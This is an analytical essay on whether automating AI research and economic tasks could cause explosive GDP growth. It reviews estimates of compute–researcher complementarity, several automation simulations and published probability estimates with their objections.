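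The study has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, so neither estimate deserves much confidence. The lower one is especially weak because Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research computing and assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by construction, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The assumed ratio also seems far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. The two ratios may define research differently, and a constant error would not bias σ, but nobody seems to know whether the error was constant.

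Even if σ is below 1, the effect depends on how far below. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay accounts for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If computing power accounts for the other two-thirds and stays fixed, unlimited AI researchers would raise total research effort by these amounts:

| σ between researchers and computing power | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
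|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum rise in research effort | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 5-fold | 38-fold |

At a σ of 0.5 or less, automating AI research would hardly speed it up. At 0.9, automation could produce years of very rapid progress before the limit mattered. The inputs are complements at both values, and a software-only explosion would eventually stop in either case. Adding chips would also raise the limit, so a shortage of computing power would tie software progress to the pace of chip production rather than end it.

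Researchers could also find ways to use fewer chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions better extrapolation from small experiments, software that runs each experiment with less computation, and a shift to less computation-heavy methods. In Whitfill and Wu's model, researchers who can learn from experiments a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many. A one-time gain of that kind only postpones the limit. Removing it would require AI to keep getting better at extrapolating.

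Even good algorithms might be useless without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each improvement works only above a certain scale of training. Automated research would then produce a backlog of algorithms that companies couldn't use until they had built more data centres. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales, which suggests that this happens to some degree.

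### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the loop in AI research is already strong enough to sustain itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which requires about 15% more research effort if r is 1. Progress then accelerates by itself if each new point makes AI researchers at least 15% more productive.

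Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at no more than 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The actual figure is probably lower because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Faster engineering also raises total research effort by a smaller proportion, since experiments take time and chips.

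The conclusion that the loop was too weak is reasonable, but the margin is small. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% average. An average over 16 points also wouldn't show a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the gain over those would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and the calculation doesn't include any of the models released in autumn 2026.

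Tests suggest that AI agents can do the engineering in research but not yet open-ended research. On well-defined optimisation problems, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that such tests cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers. In each of its two case studies, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

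Two papers are a small sample. But if agents can do only the engineering, the remaining work could slow automated research no matter how fast the engineering becomes.

If AI stays much better at optimisation than at open-ended work, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even making that process free would only double overall efficiency, and progress would then stall until someone improved the other. They also consider a sustained but narrow acceleration, in which AI gets better quickly at mathematics, programming and its own algorithms but slowly at most other work. This would meet the condition for a software explosion but could leave GDP growth almost unchanged, because even infinitely good software would add only 1–2% to output if the rest of the economy stayed the same.

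## How fast the gains arrive: simulations of gradual automation

Progress in AI research changes GDP only as machines take over work in the rest of the economy, and the pace of that automation determines whether growth becomes explosive. If output rises a hundredfold, growth averages 58% a year when the rise takes ten years and 6% when it takes eighty. Formulas based on σ and f don't give the timing. Simulations of gradual automation estimate it, but their results differ enormously.

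### Why steady automation puts growth at the end

When machines are plentiful and displaced workers move freely, output is proportional to (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), so its growth depends on how fast f shrinks relative to its current size:

growth ≈ x / (1 − σ)

Here x, the automation rate, is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Automating five of every hundred tasks reduces the human share by 5% when people do all of them, but by half when people do only ten. Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from this that if tasks are complements and automation proceeds at a steady pace, most of the growth comes near the end.

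The table shows this for an economy with σ at 0.5 and unlimited machine input. The economy automates the same number of tasks each year until 90% are automated. Output rises a hundredfold in every row.

| Years to automate 90% of tasks | Average growth | Growth in first year | Growth in last year | Years with growth above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 21% | 261% | last 7 |
| 20 | 26% | 10% | 110% | last 5 |
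| 40 | 12% | 5% | 50% | last 3 |
| 80 | 6% | 2% | 24% | none |

In the twenty-year case, the first half of the automation raises output 3.3-fold and the second half raises it another 30-fold. Growth in the tenth year is 17%, which is remarkable but gives little indication of how large the later gains will be.

US automation has not followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 22% of all tasks between 1950 and 1975, 17% in the next 25 years and 9% between 2000 and 2023. The pace fell almost exactly in proportion to the number of tasks left, so x stayed close to 1.7% a year. A constant x produces constant growth, so an economy could automate most of its original tasks without a late surge in growth.

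If firms adopt AI slowly, growth could even be fastest at the start. Suppose AI suddenly becomes able to do 90% of tasks, and each year firms automate about a tenth of those that people still do. At σ = 0.4, output grows by 16% in the first year, 14% in the tenth and 10% in the twentieth. Output eventually grows 46-fold, but annual growth never reaches 30%. Late growth therefore results from automating a constant number of tasks each year, and whether automation will proceed that way is an open question.

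### How Jones and Tonetti measure past automation

Estimating x requires knowing which tasks were automated at each date, and no statistical agency records this. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to fill the gap. For each industry, they asked it to list 100 to 150 tasks that were needed both in the past and today and that people could in principle do. They then asked what fraction of each task was automated at roughly ten-year intervals, and took a simple average. For US private business, this gives an automated share of 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

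The next step is to work out how much this automation contributed to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra machines and workers don't explain. A firm switches from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now benefits from machines that keep improving faster than people do. In their accounting,

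productivity growth = growth common to all tasks + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

The lead is how many percentage points faster machines improve each year than people do. For private business since 1950, the figures are 1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, so machines' improvement accounts for essentially all measured productivity growth. The lead is at least 3.2 points in every industry studied and reaches 9.5 points in computer manufacturing.

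One assumption behind these figures is that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. Without this assumption, the figures would not be reliable limits.

They also tested how the results for private business change with σ and with the measured automation rate:

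| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth common to all tasks, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead over people, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | no figure |

As the last column shows, if ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, machines' lead over people almost disappears, and so does the evidence that automation caused most of the growth. In software, machines fall behind people. Jones and Tonetti warned in January that their results were weakest where they relied on ChatGPT. The fixed task list also omits newer work that only people can do, so the human share of all work may have fallen more slowly than the estimate suggests.

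The headline results changed between drafts. In the January draft, machines' lead was at least five points in every sector, and stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all productivity growth. The March draft lowers these figures to three points and 87%. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3 can explain the change, since the March calculations at σ = 0.5 come close to the January results. According to notes on a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, automation contributed around half of past economic growth. That is compatible with 87% of productivity growth, because the accumulation of machines also makes each worker more productive.

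### From past automation to future growth

Jones and Tonetti measure the automation rate in the historical accounting, then build a model that generates it. All figures from here on come from the draft of 29 March 2026 unless otherwise dated. The paper became a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on 23 November.

A fixed share of output funds research, which produces ideas with returns (r) of one-third. Each 1% rise in the stock of ideas makes machines 4.1% better and people 0.5% better at their tasks. Tasks range from those where machines have the greatest advantage over people to those where they have the least, and firms use machines or people for each task, whichever is cheaper. As machines improve and wages rise, people do fewer tasks. Output grows, which funds more research and more machines. People save 20% of output, machines wear out at 5% a year, and the population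 grows by 1% a year.

The model has only one automation process. Research uses the same output as everything else, so machines take over research and production at the same pace. The model therefore can't represent AI that automates research long before plumbing, as AI does in the six-year singularity simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

Jones and Tonetti choose the shape of machines' advantage to fit the automated share of tasks and capital's share of income in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. Those data contain no information about the very hardest tasks, so they simulate three possible endings:

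- Machines eventually do every task. Capital's share of income rises to 100% and growth explodes.
- People always keep 3% of tasks. Growth speeds up for a long time, then falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.
- The human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Capital's share settles at about 36%, and growth may or may not explode.

The draft simulates these endings with two sets of parameter values. In the first, machines improve as they have across US business. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% to only 2.5% by 2075, and for the next 75 years the three endings can't be told apart. The draft also puts income in 2060 at 13% above its old trend, but growth that rises this slowly would take until about 2075 to produce that gain, so one of the dates is probably wrong. Whichever date is wrong, growth is still barely above 2% in 2040.

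In the second set, machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and a 1% rise in ideas makes them 10% better. Growth is 4.2% a year at the start, 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. It averages about 14% during the 2040s, so it passes the 30% threshold only in the 2050s. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

The computer-industry simulation starts in 2020, and US growth since then has been far below the roughly 5% it projects for the mid-2020s. Starting it in 2026 instead would delay 6% growth to 2036 and 10% growth to about 2046. The later start seems fairer, since nobody argues that AI transformed the economy in 2020.

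These results also changed between versions. In Jones's February slides, historical growth started at 1.4% and reached 1.8% in 2040. By the 1 May slides, Jones had renamed the faster case "Moore's Law Everywhere" and raised its growth to 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Income in that version reaches 23.5 times its old trend by 2050, up from 7.4 times in the March draft. The slow case changed much less, from 2.5% in the March draft to 2.6%.

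Part of the acceleration in the slow case may not come from AI. To match the historical record, the model needs "other" productivity growth of −0.6% a year, a residual that might reflect resources going to the wrong firms. Jones and Tonetti assume this drag fades slowly to zero, which would add about 0.6 percentage points to growth, slightly more than the whole increase they simulate up to 2075. If the drag persists, even this modest speed-up could largely disappear.

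### The index of increasing returns

Whether growth eventually explodes in the third ending depends on a single number, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It does the same job as the expression r/(1−d) in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, and measures how much further growth results from a given amount of growth after a full turn of the cycle:

Φ = r × (people's gain from ideas + k/(1−k) × machines' gain from ideas)

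Here k is capital's long-run share of income. Better machines matter in proportion to k because k is the share of spending that goes to tasks machines do. Dividing by 1−k accounts for the additional machines built with the extra output. With k at about 36%, Φ is 0.95 when machines improve at their historical rate and 2.06 when they all improve as fast as computers.

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at a steady rate of Φ/(1−Φ) times population growth. With the population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives 19% a year, and anything above about 0.97 gives more than 30%. So the slow case also reaches growth about ten times today's, but it takes centuries to get there.

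A simpler version of the index links it to data:

Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + x/(1−σ)) / total output growth

Φ is 0.98 when people improve by 0.5% a year, x is 1.7%, σ is 0.3 and output grows by 3%. The next table varies σ and x and keeps the other two inputs fixed.

| σ | Automation rate 0.85% | Automation rate 1.7% | Automation rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
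| 0.4 | 0.64 | 1.11 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 2.83 |

At the historical automation rate, Φ crosses 1 when σ is 0.32, which is close to the paper's 0.3 and well within the range of plausible estimates. It also crosses 1 if σ stays at 0.3 and the automation rate is 1.75% instead of 1.7%. The 1.7% figure came from ChatGPT, and any reasonable margin of error for it would be far larger than that difference. A full recalibration could move the crossing point, because a higher σ changes what the same historical data imply about machines' improvement and the shape of their advantage.

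The published numbers are also inconsistent. The draft's formula for capital's long-run share is 1/(μ(1−σ)), where μ describes how steeply machines' advantage falls from easy tasks to hard ones. The published values, μ = 3.46 and σ = 0.3, give a share of 41%, not 36%. They also raise Φ for the historical case to 1.13, so even a continuation of US history would end in a growth explosion. A σ of 0.2, which Bayesian Investor cited in July, does give 36%. Either μ or σ is probably a misprint or left over from another version.

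But raising Φ just above 1 makes almost no difference this century. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the time to an explosion, 1/((Φ−1) × initial growth). At Φ = 1.13 and initial growth of 2%, that is nearly four centuries. For the computer-industry case, the formula gives 23 years, but the full simulation takes almost forty because the tasks still done by humans slow growth. Φ indicates whether growth will eventually explode, but the automation rate matters much more for whether that happens within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

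### Whether the past automation rate applies to AI

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak at a conference, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and argues that the historical trend is the wrong guide. Earlier machines each did one kind of task, so every new task needed a new invention. Since about a decade ago, in the blogger's account, AI systems have learned skills that carry over from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show this change. The blogger also cites tests by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI can complete increasingly long tasks, and predicts that physical work will follow.

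The growth formula suggests that the slow growth in these simulations comes mainly from the automation rate, contrary to the post's claim that it comes almost entirely from σ. With an automation rate of 1.7%, automation alone produces 30% growth only if σ exceeds 0.93, far above any credible estimate for tasks. If σ is 0.3, 30% growth requires an automation rate of about 17%. That rate is extreme by historical standards, but it is what the arrival of capable general-purpose robots would mean, which supports the post's emphasis on robots.

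The same formula can translate other forecasts into automation rates. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect several predictions from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of 30% and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. At σ = 0.3, and if automation supplied all of the growth, these forecasts would require the following rates:

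| Yearly growth | Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Years for the human share to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (US history) | 1.7% | 41 |
| 4–5% | 3% | 20–25 |
| 10–15% | 7–9% | 7–10 |
| 30% | 17% | 4 |
| 100% | 38% | 1.4 |

AI's abilities have recently improved at a pace near the bottom of this table. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in thirteen months, a pace that removes 37% of the remaining failures each year. If firms automated the whole economy that quickly, output would nearly double every year. But the index covers only some kinds of remote work, and it measures what AI can do before any firm has reorganised to use it.

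Moll and Imas base their scepticism on that last gap. They believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, and even that requires automation nearly twice as fast as in the past. They expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", Milton Friedman's phrase about monetary policy.

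Jones offers two examples of such lags. Self-driving cars completed a desert course in a US government competition in 2005, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, since reading scans is only part of the job. Both examples are good reasons not to equate a demonstration with a change in the economy. But they involve systems built for a single purpose, so we can't tell from them whether more general AI will spread faster.

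The industry data partly support each side. The automation rate for US business as a whole has fallen slightly since 2000. In software, it rose substantially, to more than 4% a year, even before AI could write most kinds of code. If AI raises the automation rate of other office work to that of software, growth would resemble the early years of the computer-industry case. Explosive growth by 2040 would require an automation rate that no industry in the study has sustained.

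### How the difficulty of tasks shapes the path

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) offer a way to think about future automation rates without extrapolating from history. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and let technology automate increasingly complex ones. The speed of automation then depends on how many tasks lie at each level of complexity.

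Suppose the difficulty of the tasks AI can handle rises tenfold every two years. If human tasks are spread evenly over ten tenfold steps in difficulty, machines take over 5% of the original tasks each year and can do all of them after twenty years. With σ = 0.5 and plentiful machines, growth rises from 11% in the first year to 21% in the tenth and 125% in the eighteenth. If instead there is no limit to how hard tasks can be, and each tenfold advance automates a fifth of the remaining tasks, growth is a constant 25% a year and people still do 11% of tasks after twenty years. The two economies have the same technology and differ only in how many very hard tasks there are.

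Jones and Tonetti's history resembles the second kind of economy, which has a long tail of difficult work, although progress was much slower. Erdil and Besiroglu's steady automation resembles the first. Nobody has measured how difficulty is distributed across the tasks that people still do, so a model that fits the past perfectly can still be wrong about the future. If most remaining tasks need the same few abilities, such as dexterity or keeping track of a long project, machines that gain those abilities could take over many tasks almost at once.

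Korinek and Suh focus on wages, which depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the building of machines. In their model, wages can rise forever if tasks become rarer slowly enough as difficulty increases. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than investors add machines.

In a small version of such a model, people and machines each do half of the tasks, σ is 0.5, there are two machines for every worker, and each machine is as productive as a person at the tasks it can do. Workers earn two-thirds of income. New software then enables machines to do half of the tasks that people had kept. There are too few machines to do all the tasks they now can, so many people still do automatable work, at a wage that matches the cost of a machine. Output rises by 12.5% and wages fall by 44%.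 The return on machines more than doubles, which encourages investment, and wages recover once the number of machines has grown 2.25-fold. When it has quadrupled, wages are twice their original level.

If machines could do every task instead, wages would stay 44% below their starting point no matter how many machines people built, while output could grow without limit. The example also shows why a high automation rate does not guarantee fast growth. Machines suddenly became able to do a quarter of all the work, but output rose by only an eighth until investment caught up.

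### GATE's much faster path

Epoch AI's *GATE*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, derives the pace of automation from computing power. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and algorithms. Together these determine how much effective computing power is available to train AI, and AI can do a larger share of tasks as that amount grows. Chips not used for training run digital workers, whose output helps fund further investment. By default, investors foresee the whole transition and plan for it. An interactive website lets users change the assumptions.

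Growth in 2027 is 23% on the default path, compared with about 2% in Jones and Tonetti's historical case. The model allows growth above 20% with only 30% of tasks automated, as Potlogea and Ho found, despite weak links. If people must do the other 70% of tasks, total labour can rise by 43% before any task becomes a bottleneck. In the default settings, a 1% rise in labour raises output by 0.65%, so adding all that labour within a year would raise output by 26%.

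For the model's workforce of 3.6 billion, the extra labour equals about 1.5 billion digital workers. Nvidia's chips could have run roughly 44 million digital workers in early 2026. If that number kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 1.5 billion around spring 2030. So 23% growth in 2027 is implausible even if the necessary software appears immediately, which supports Potlogea and Ho's own doubts about the default timing.

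A similar surge in the early 2030s is harder to rule out. It would require chip production to keep growing at its recent pace, AI to do 30% of the world's tasks as well as people do, and firms to put over a billion digital workers to use almost as soon as the chips were ready. The last condition is the most doubtful, and the default settings allow little time for businesses to test and reorganise, which takes years. Growth also can't stay that high if automation stops at 30%, because once digital workers have taken over those tasks, the 70% that people still do will hold it back.

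Growth near full automation stayed explosive in Potlogea and Ho's tests without reallocation and with less investment, so such frictions affect when explosive growth arrives more than whether it does, as in Jones and Tonetti's faster case. Golub objects that *GATE* holds complementarity fixed. If AI becomes easier to substitute for people as it improves, the model would overstate the bottlenecks late in the transition.

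*GATE* and Jones and Tonetti both treat tasks as complements and let investment and research reinforce automation. Their results for the next fifteen years differ mainly because *GATE* extrapolates from progress in chips and algorithms, while Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from 73 years of machine use by US firms. The historical record includes the delays between invention and use, but it contains no machine that could learn most jobs. Coey noticed the same divide between AI researchers who expect large effects within years and economists who forecast 4% more output by 2040.

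The table below compares the paths. The two rows for steady automation apply Erdil and Besiroglu's formula with a start in 2027 and unlimited machine input. The last two rows are forecasts, not simulations. Growth of about 10% in 2030 would already break with every trend in GDP. By 2040, growth would be nearly explosive if automating 90% of tasks takes twenty years, but 7% if it takes forty.

| Path | σ | How automation proceeds | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2040 |
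|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, US history (March 2026) | 0.3 | 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year, rising slowly | about 2% | just over 2% |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry (March 2026) | 0.3 | about 4% of remaining human tasks a year, rising | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Jones, "Moore's Law Everywhere" (May 2026) | 0.2, as cited in July | as above, with faster acceleration | 7.3% | 13% |
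| Steady automation over 40 years | 0.5 | 2.25% of all tasks a year | 5% | 7% |
| Steady automation over 20 years | 0.5 | 4.5% of all tasks a year | 11% | 26% |
| *GATE*, default settings | below 1 | follows computing power used in training | 23% as early as 2027 | – |
| Moll and Imas | – | long and variable lags | 4–5% | 4–5% |
| Bayesian Investor | – | general-purpose robots by about 2030 | – | at least 30% |

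## From parameter ranges to probabilities

A simulation calculates the growth that follows from its settings, but someone still has to judge how likely those settings are. Trammell and Korinek compare what different models imply and leave that judgement to the reader. To get a probability of explosive growth, the reader would have to assign a weight to every model and every value of its parameters.

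Davidson chooses such weights by judgement, as do Erdil and Besiroglu. Their estimates combine the question of whether AI able to do nearly all work will arrive this century with the separate question of whether explosive growth would follow if it did.

### Davidson's 30%

The main text of Davidson's report gives only a lower bound on the probability of explosive growth. It puts the chance of sufficiently advanced AI above 30% and the chance of explosive growth given such AI above one-third, so the overall chance is more than 10%. An appendix gives the central estimate of the overall chance, about 30%.

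The appendix starts with a 45% chance that by 2080 developers will have built a "virtual worker", AI that can do anything a top-quality remote employee can. This figure is a weighted average of three estimates. Davidson gives 70% of the weight to a 50% estimate based on Cotra's study of computing costs, although Cotra's own best guess was 70%. The remaining weight goes to a survey of AI researchers, which gives a 45% chance, and Davidson's earlier report on historical analogies, which gives 15%. The survey figure is also an average, because the researchers put the chance at about 30% or 60% depending on how the question described full automation.

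For growth given such AI, Davidson begins with 80% confidence in models where new ideas drive growth. Other models also predict explosive growth, which raises the figure to 90%. It then goes back down to 80%, because nobody has seen any of these models tested in an economy where machines can replace all labour. A 25% chance of some unforeseen bottleneck leaves 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. Adding a 2% chance of explosive growth without the AI, the total is

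0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 28%

which Davidson rounds to 30%. The 30% therefore already includes the chance that the AI never arrives, and the figure to compare with other conditional estimates is 60%. Davidson would have chosen 75% without breaking the question into steps, and adds that the overall estimate might be 15% or 60% on a different day.

The next table repeats the calculation with other inputs.

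| Chance of a virtual worker by 2080 | Explosive growth given the AI: 33% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (historical analogies) | 7% | 11% | 13% |
| 45% (Davidson) | 16% | 28% | 35% |
| 70% (Cotra's best guess) | 24% | 43% | 53% |
| 90% (Cotra's high estimate) | 30% | 54% | 68% |

The forecast about AI matters more here than the economics. Progress since 2021, such as the rise from 2.5% to 41% on the Remote Labor Index, is a good reason to move to a lower row but helps little in choosing a column.

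Several reviewers of the report's drafts hold views that bear on the 60%. Ben Garfinkel argues that growth may have stepped up once, slowly, between about 1500 and 1900, instead of accelerating for thousands of years. If so, history gives less support to the feedback between output and ideas. Davidson considers the ancient data too poor to settle the matter, and replies that anyone who believes in past step changes still needs a reason to rule out another. David Roodman found that the Industrial Revolution was faster than his own model of accelerating growth predicted. Korinek suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow at 30% a year while the human economy it traded with did not.

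Davidson also extrapolated from history without any theory. Each time world output has doubled, its growth rate has risen by about 40% on average. Starting from 3%, growth would pass 30% after seven doublings, or about 75 years. A version with random variation gives a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2093, whereas Roodman's model gives 50% by the early 2040s. Most of the difference is because growth in Roodman's model quickly returns to its long-run curve, although actual growth has been below that curve for decades. Neither model accounts for the end of the link between output and population, so they support keeping an open mind about explosive growth more than they support any specific probability.

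### The nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that capable AI exists, then rate how likely each of nine objections is to block explosive growth. They use "unlikely" for a 10–33% chance and "very unlikely" for 1–10%.

| Objection | Rating | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% | The incentives to use AI are enormous, and rules would have to last for decades almost everywhere |
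| Other inputs run short | 10–33% | Land and energy use could grow about a hundredfold first |
| Automation is slow | 10–33% | Automating the last tasks raises output most |
| AI is too hard to align with people's goals | 10–33% | This blocks growth only if people keep many tasks and σ is low |
| GDP statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Statisticians would have to make large errors in one direction and not correct them |
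| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | Cheap machine workers could be enough |
| People prefer human work | 1–10% | The preference would have to cover a large share of tasks |
| Past technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics limits growth | 1–10% | The limits are far away |

No formula produces these ratings, but for missing inputs Erdil and Besiroglu do start from one. Since farming began, growth has risen by a factor of about 30, or 1.5 powers of ten, and they count one new bottleneck along the way, population. A version of Laplace's rule, which estimates how often an event will recur from how often it has happened, then gives the chance of another bottleneck before growth rises tenfold:

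1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

They lower this to "unlikely" because today's returns to labour and capital seem well above the 0.68 their research argument requires, and because machine workers could produce a burst of growth anyway. The 40% is a rough starting point because one past event is very little to estimate a rate from. Using the hundredfold rise in growth in the data Davidson used would reduce the 40% to 33%.

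### Regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu find this objection more plausible than it would have been ten years earlier. Developers have improved AI largely by using more data and computing power, and large data centres are easy to find. Governments could restrict the biggest training runs, the computations that create a new model. They could also require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or interpret copyright law so strictly that developers lost access to the data they need. A visible accident could build support for these measures.

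But governments that see AI as a military asset will not want to fall behind. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore compare AI rules to nuclear arms control rather than nuclear energy regulation. Countries can give up nuclear power at a moderate cost, but a country that gave up AI would lose far more income and might also be unable to defend itself. They admit that the historical record is sparse beyond England's failed ban on exporting machinery, because few technologies have ever seemed likely to raise output tenfold.

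Limits on training would also become harder to enforce. Erdil and Besiroglu think that restrictions on runs above about 10^27 operations could work for some time. But they cite estimates from computer vision that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, a run that takes 10^27 operations today would take between 10^23 and 5 × 10^24 after ten years. Regulators would have to monitor ever smaller computers, and since a human brain learns with very little energy and data, there may be no size below which they could safely stop.

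These arguments are strong against a lasting worldwide ban but weaker against delay, which may be enough to prevent explosive growth. If a hundredfold rise in output takes 25 years instead of 15, average growth falls from 36% to 20%, although some years near the end could still exceed 30%. Ordinary licensing, liability and safety rules could cause a ten-year delay without a treaty. The upper part of the 10–33% range therefore seems more reasonable than the lower part.

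### Growth that the statistics miss

Statistical agencies can be slow to count new products and might sample prices too rarely to catch a short burst of growth. Economists have often suggested that such errors hid part of the gain from computers. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that early GDP estimates in rich countries show little consistent bias when agencies later revise them. They also expect agencies to get bigger budgets and better tools as the economy grows.

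The evidence from revisions is limited, because a product missing from both the early and later estimates doesn't affect the difference between them. Evidence on free services such as Wikipedia and web search is more useful. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that counting free content would have added 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. Other estimates are somewhat higher, but Erdil and Besiroglu put the missing part at no more than about a tenth of growth. If statisticians missed a tenth of 40% growth, they would still report 36%. An error of that size would matter only if true growth were between 30% and about 33%, because measured growth would then fall below 30%.

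Errors could go either way, so Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that uncertainty about them should make confident forecasters on both sides less confident. They also point out that a failure to measure explosive growth would not stop it from happening. They consider it exceptionally unlikely (below 1%) that measurement problems would block growth "in a sense that we would care about", so these problems arguably shouldn't count as a 10–33% risk in a total meant to describe the real economy.

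### The record of past technologies

Electricity, cars and computers changed daily life while growth in rich countries stayed near 2% per person. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this is a good reason to expect little from any new technology, and they would not expect explosive growth even from cheap fusion power. They make an exception for AI because it could make labour accumulable. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu adds that labour's large share of output doesn't by itself determine how large an effect automating it would have.

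The rest of the argument has to come from the growth models. Suppose a generic technology has a 2% chance of causing explosive growth. To raise that to 50%, the evidence about AI has to be 49 times as likely if AI causes explosive growth as if it doesn't. Erdil and Besiroglu note that in almost every model where ideas drive growth, capable AI has a substantial chance of causing explosive growth. But those models share the assumption that machines can replace labour and accumulate without limit, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Precedent is also a fair reason to doubt the models themselves, and a rating of 1–10% hardly reflects that.

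### Adding up the objections

The nine ratings can't simply be added, because their total ranges from 54% to 205% and a probability can't exceed 100%. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth would be the product of the chances that each one fails. That product is 57% at the bottom of every range (0.90^5 × 0.99^4) and 9% at the top. With round figures of 20% for "unlikely" and 5% for "very unlikely", it is 27%, which means a 73% chance that at least one objection succeeds.

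Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this overstates the danger because the objections tend to succeed or fail together. Several of them limit growth by leaving some tasks to people, and that matters much more if σ is low. Take regulation, slow automation and alignment, each with a 20% chance of blocking growth. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that σ is very low, in which case each objection succeeds with a probability of 65%, and that each has only a 5% chance otherwise. The average is still 20%:

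0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 5% = 20%

If the three were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 49%. Because all three depend on σ, they mostly succeed in the same scenarios, and the chance is 35%.

But treating σ as a common cause raises the chance of explosive growth only from 27% to 34% if the other six objections stay independent. That is barely inside the range that Erdil and Besiroglu call "about as likely as not". They consider another common cause more important, namely how well large numbers of AI systems turn out to solve problems. AI that finds a way round a shortage of land may also find a way round a shortage of energy. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI is this resourceful, and that the "unlikely" objections then have a 5% chance each and the "very unlikely" ones 1%. If AI is less resourceful, the chances must be 42.5% and 11% to keep the same averages. The overall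 chance of explosive growth is then 46%, almost all of it from the case where AI is resourceful.

So the near-even verdict holds only if the ratings are towards the bottom of their ranges or the objections share a strong common cause. The total also depends on how finely one divides the objections. If they are treated as independent, splitting regulation into copyright, safety and licensing would raise the total risk without any new evidence.

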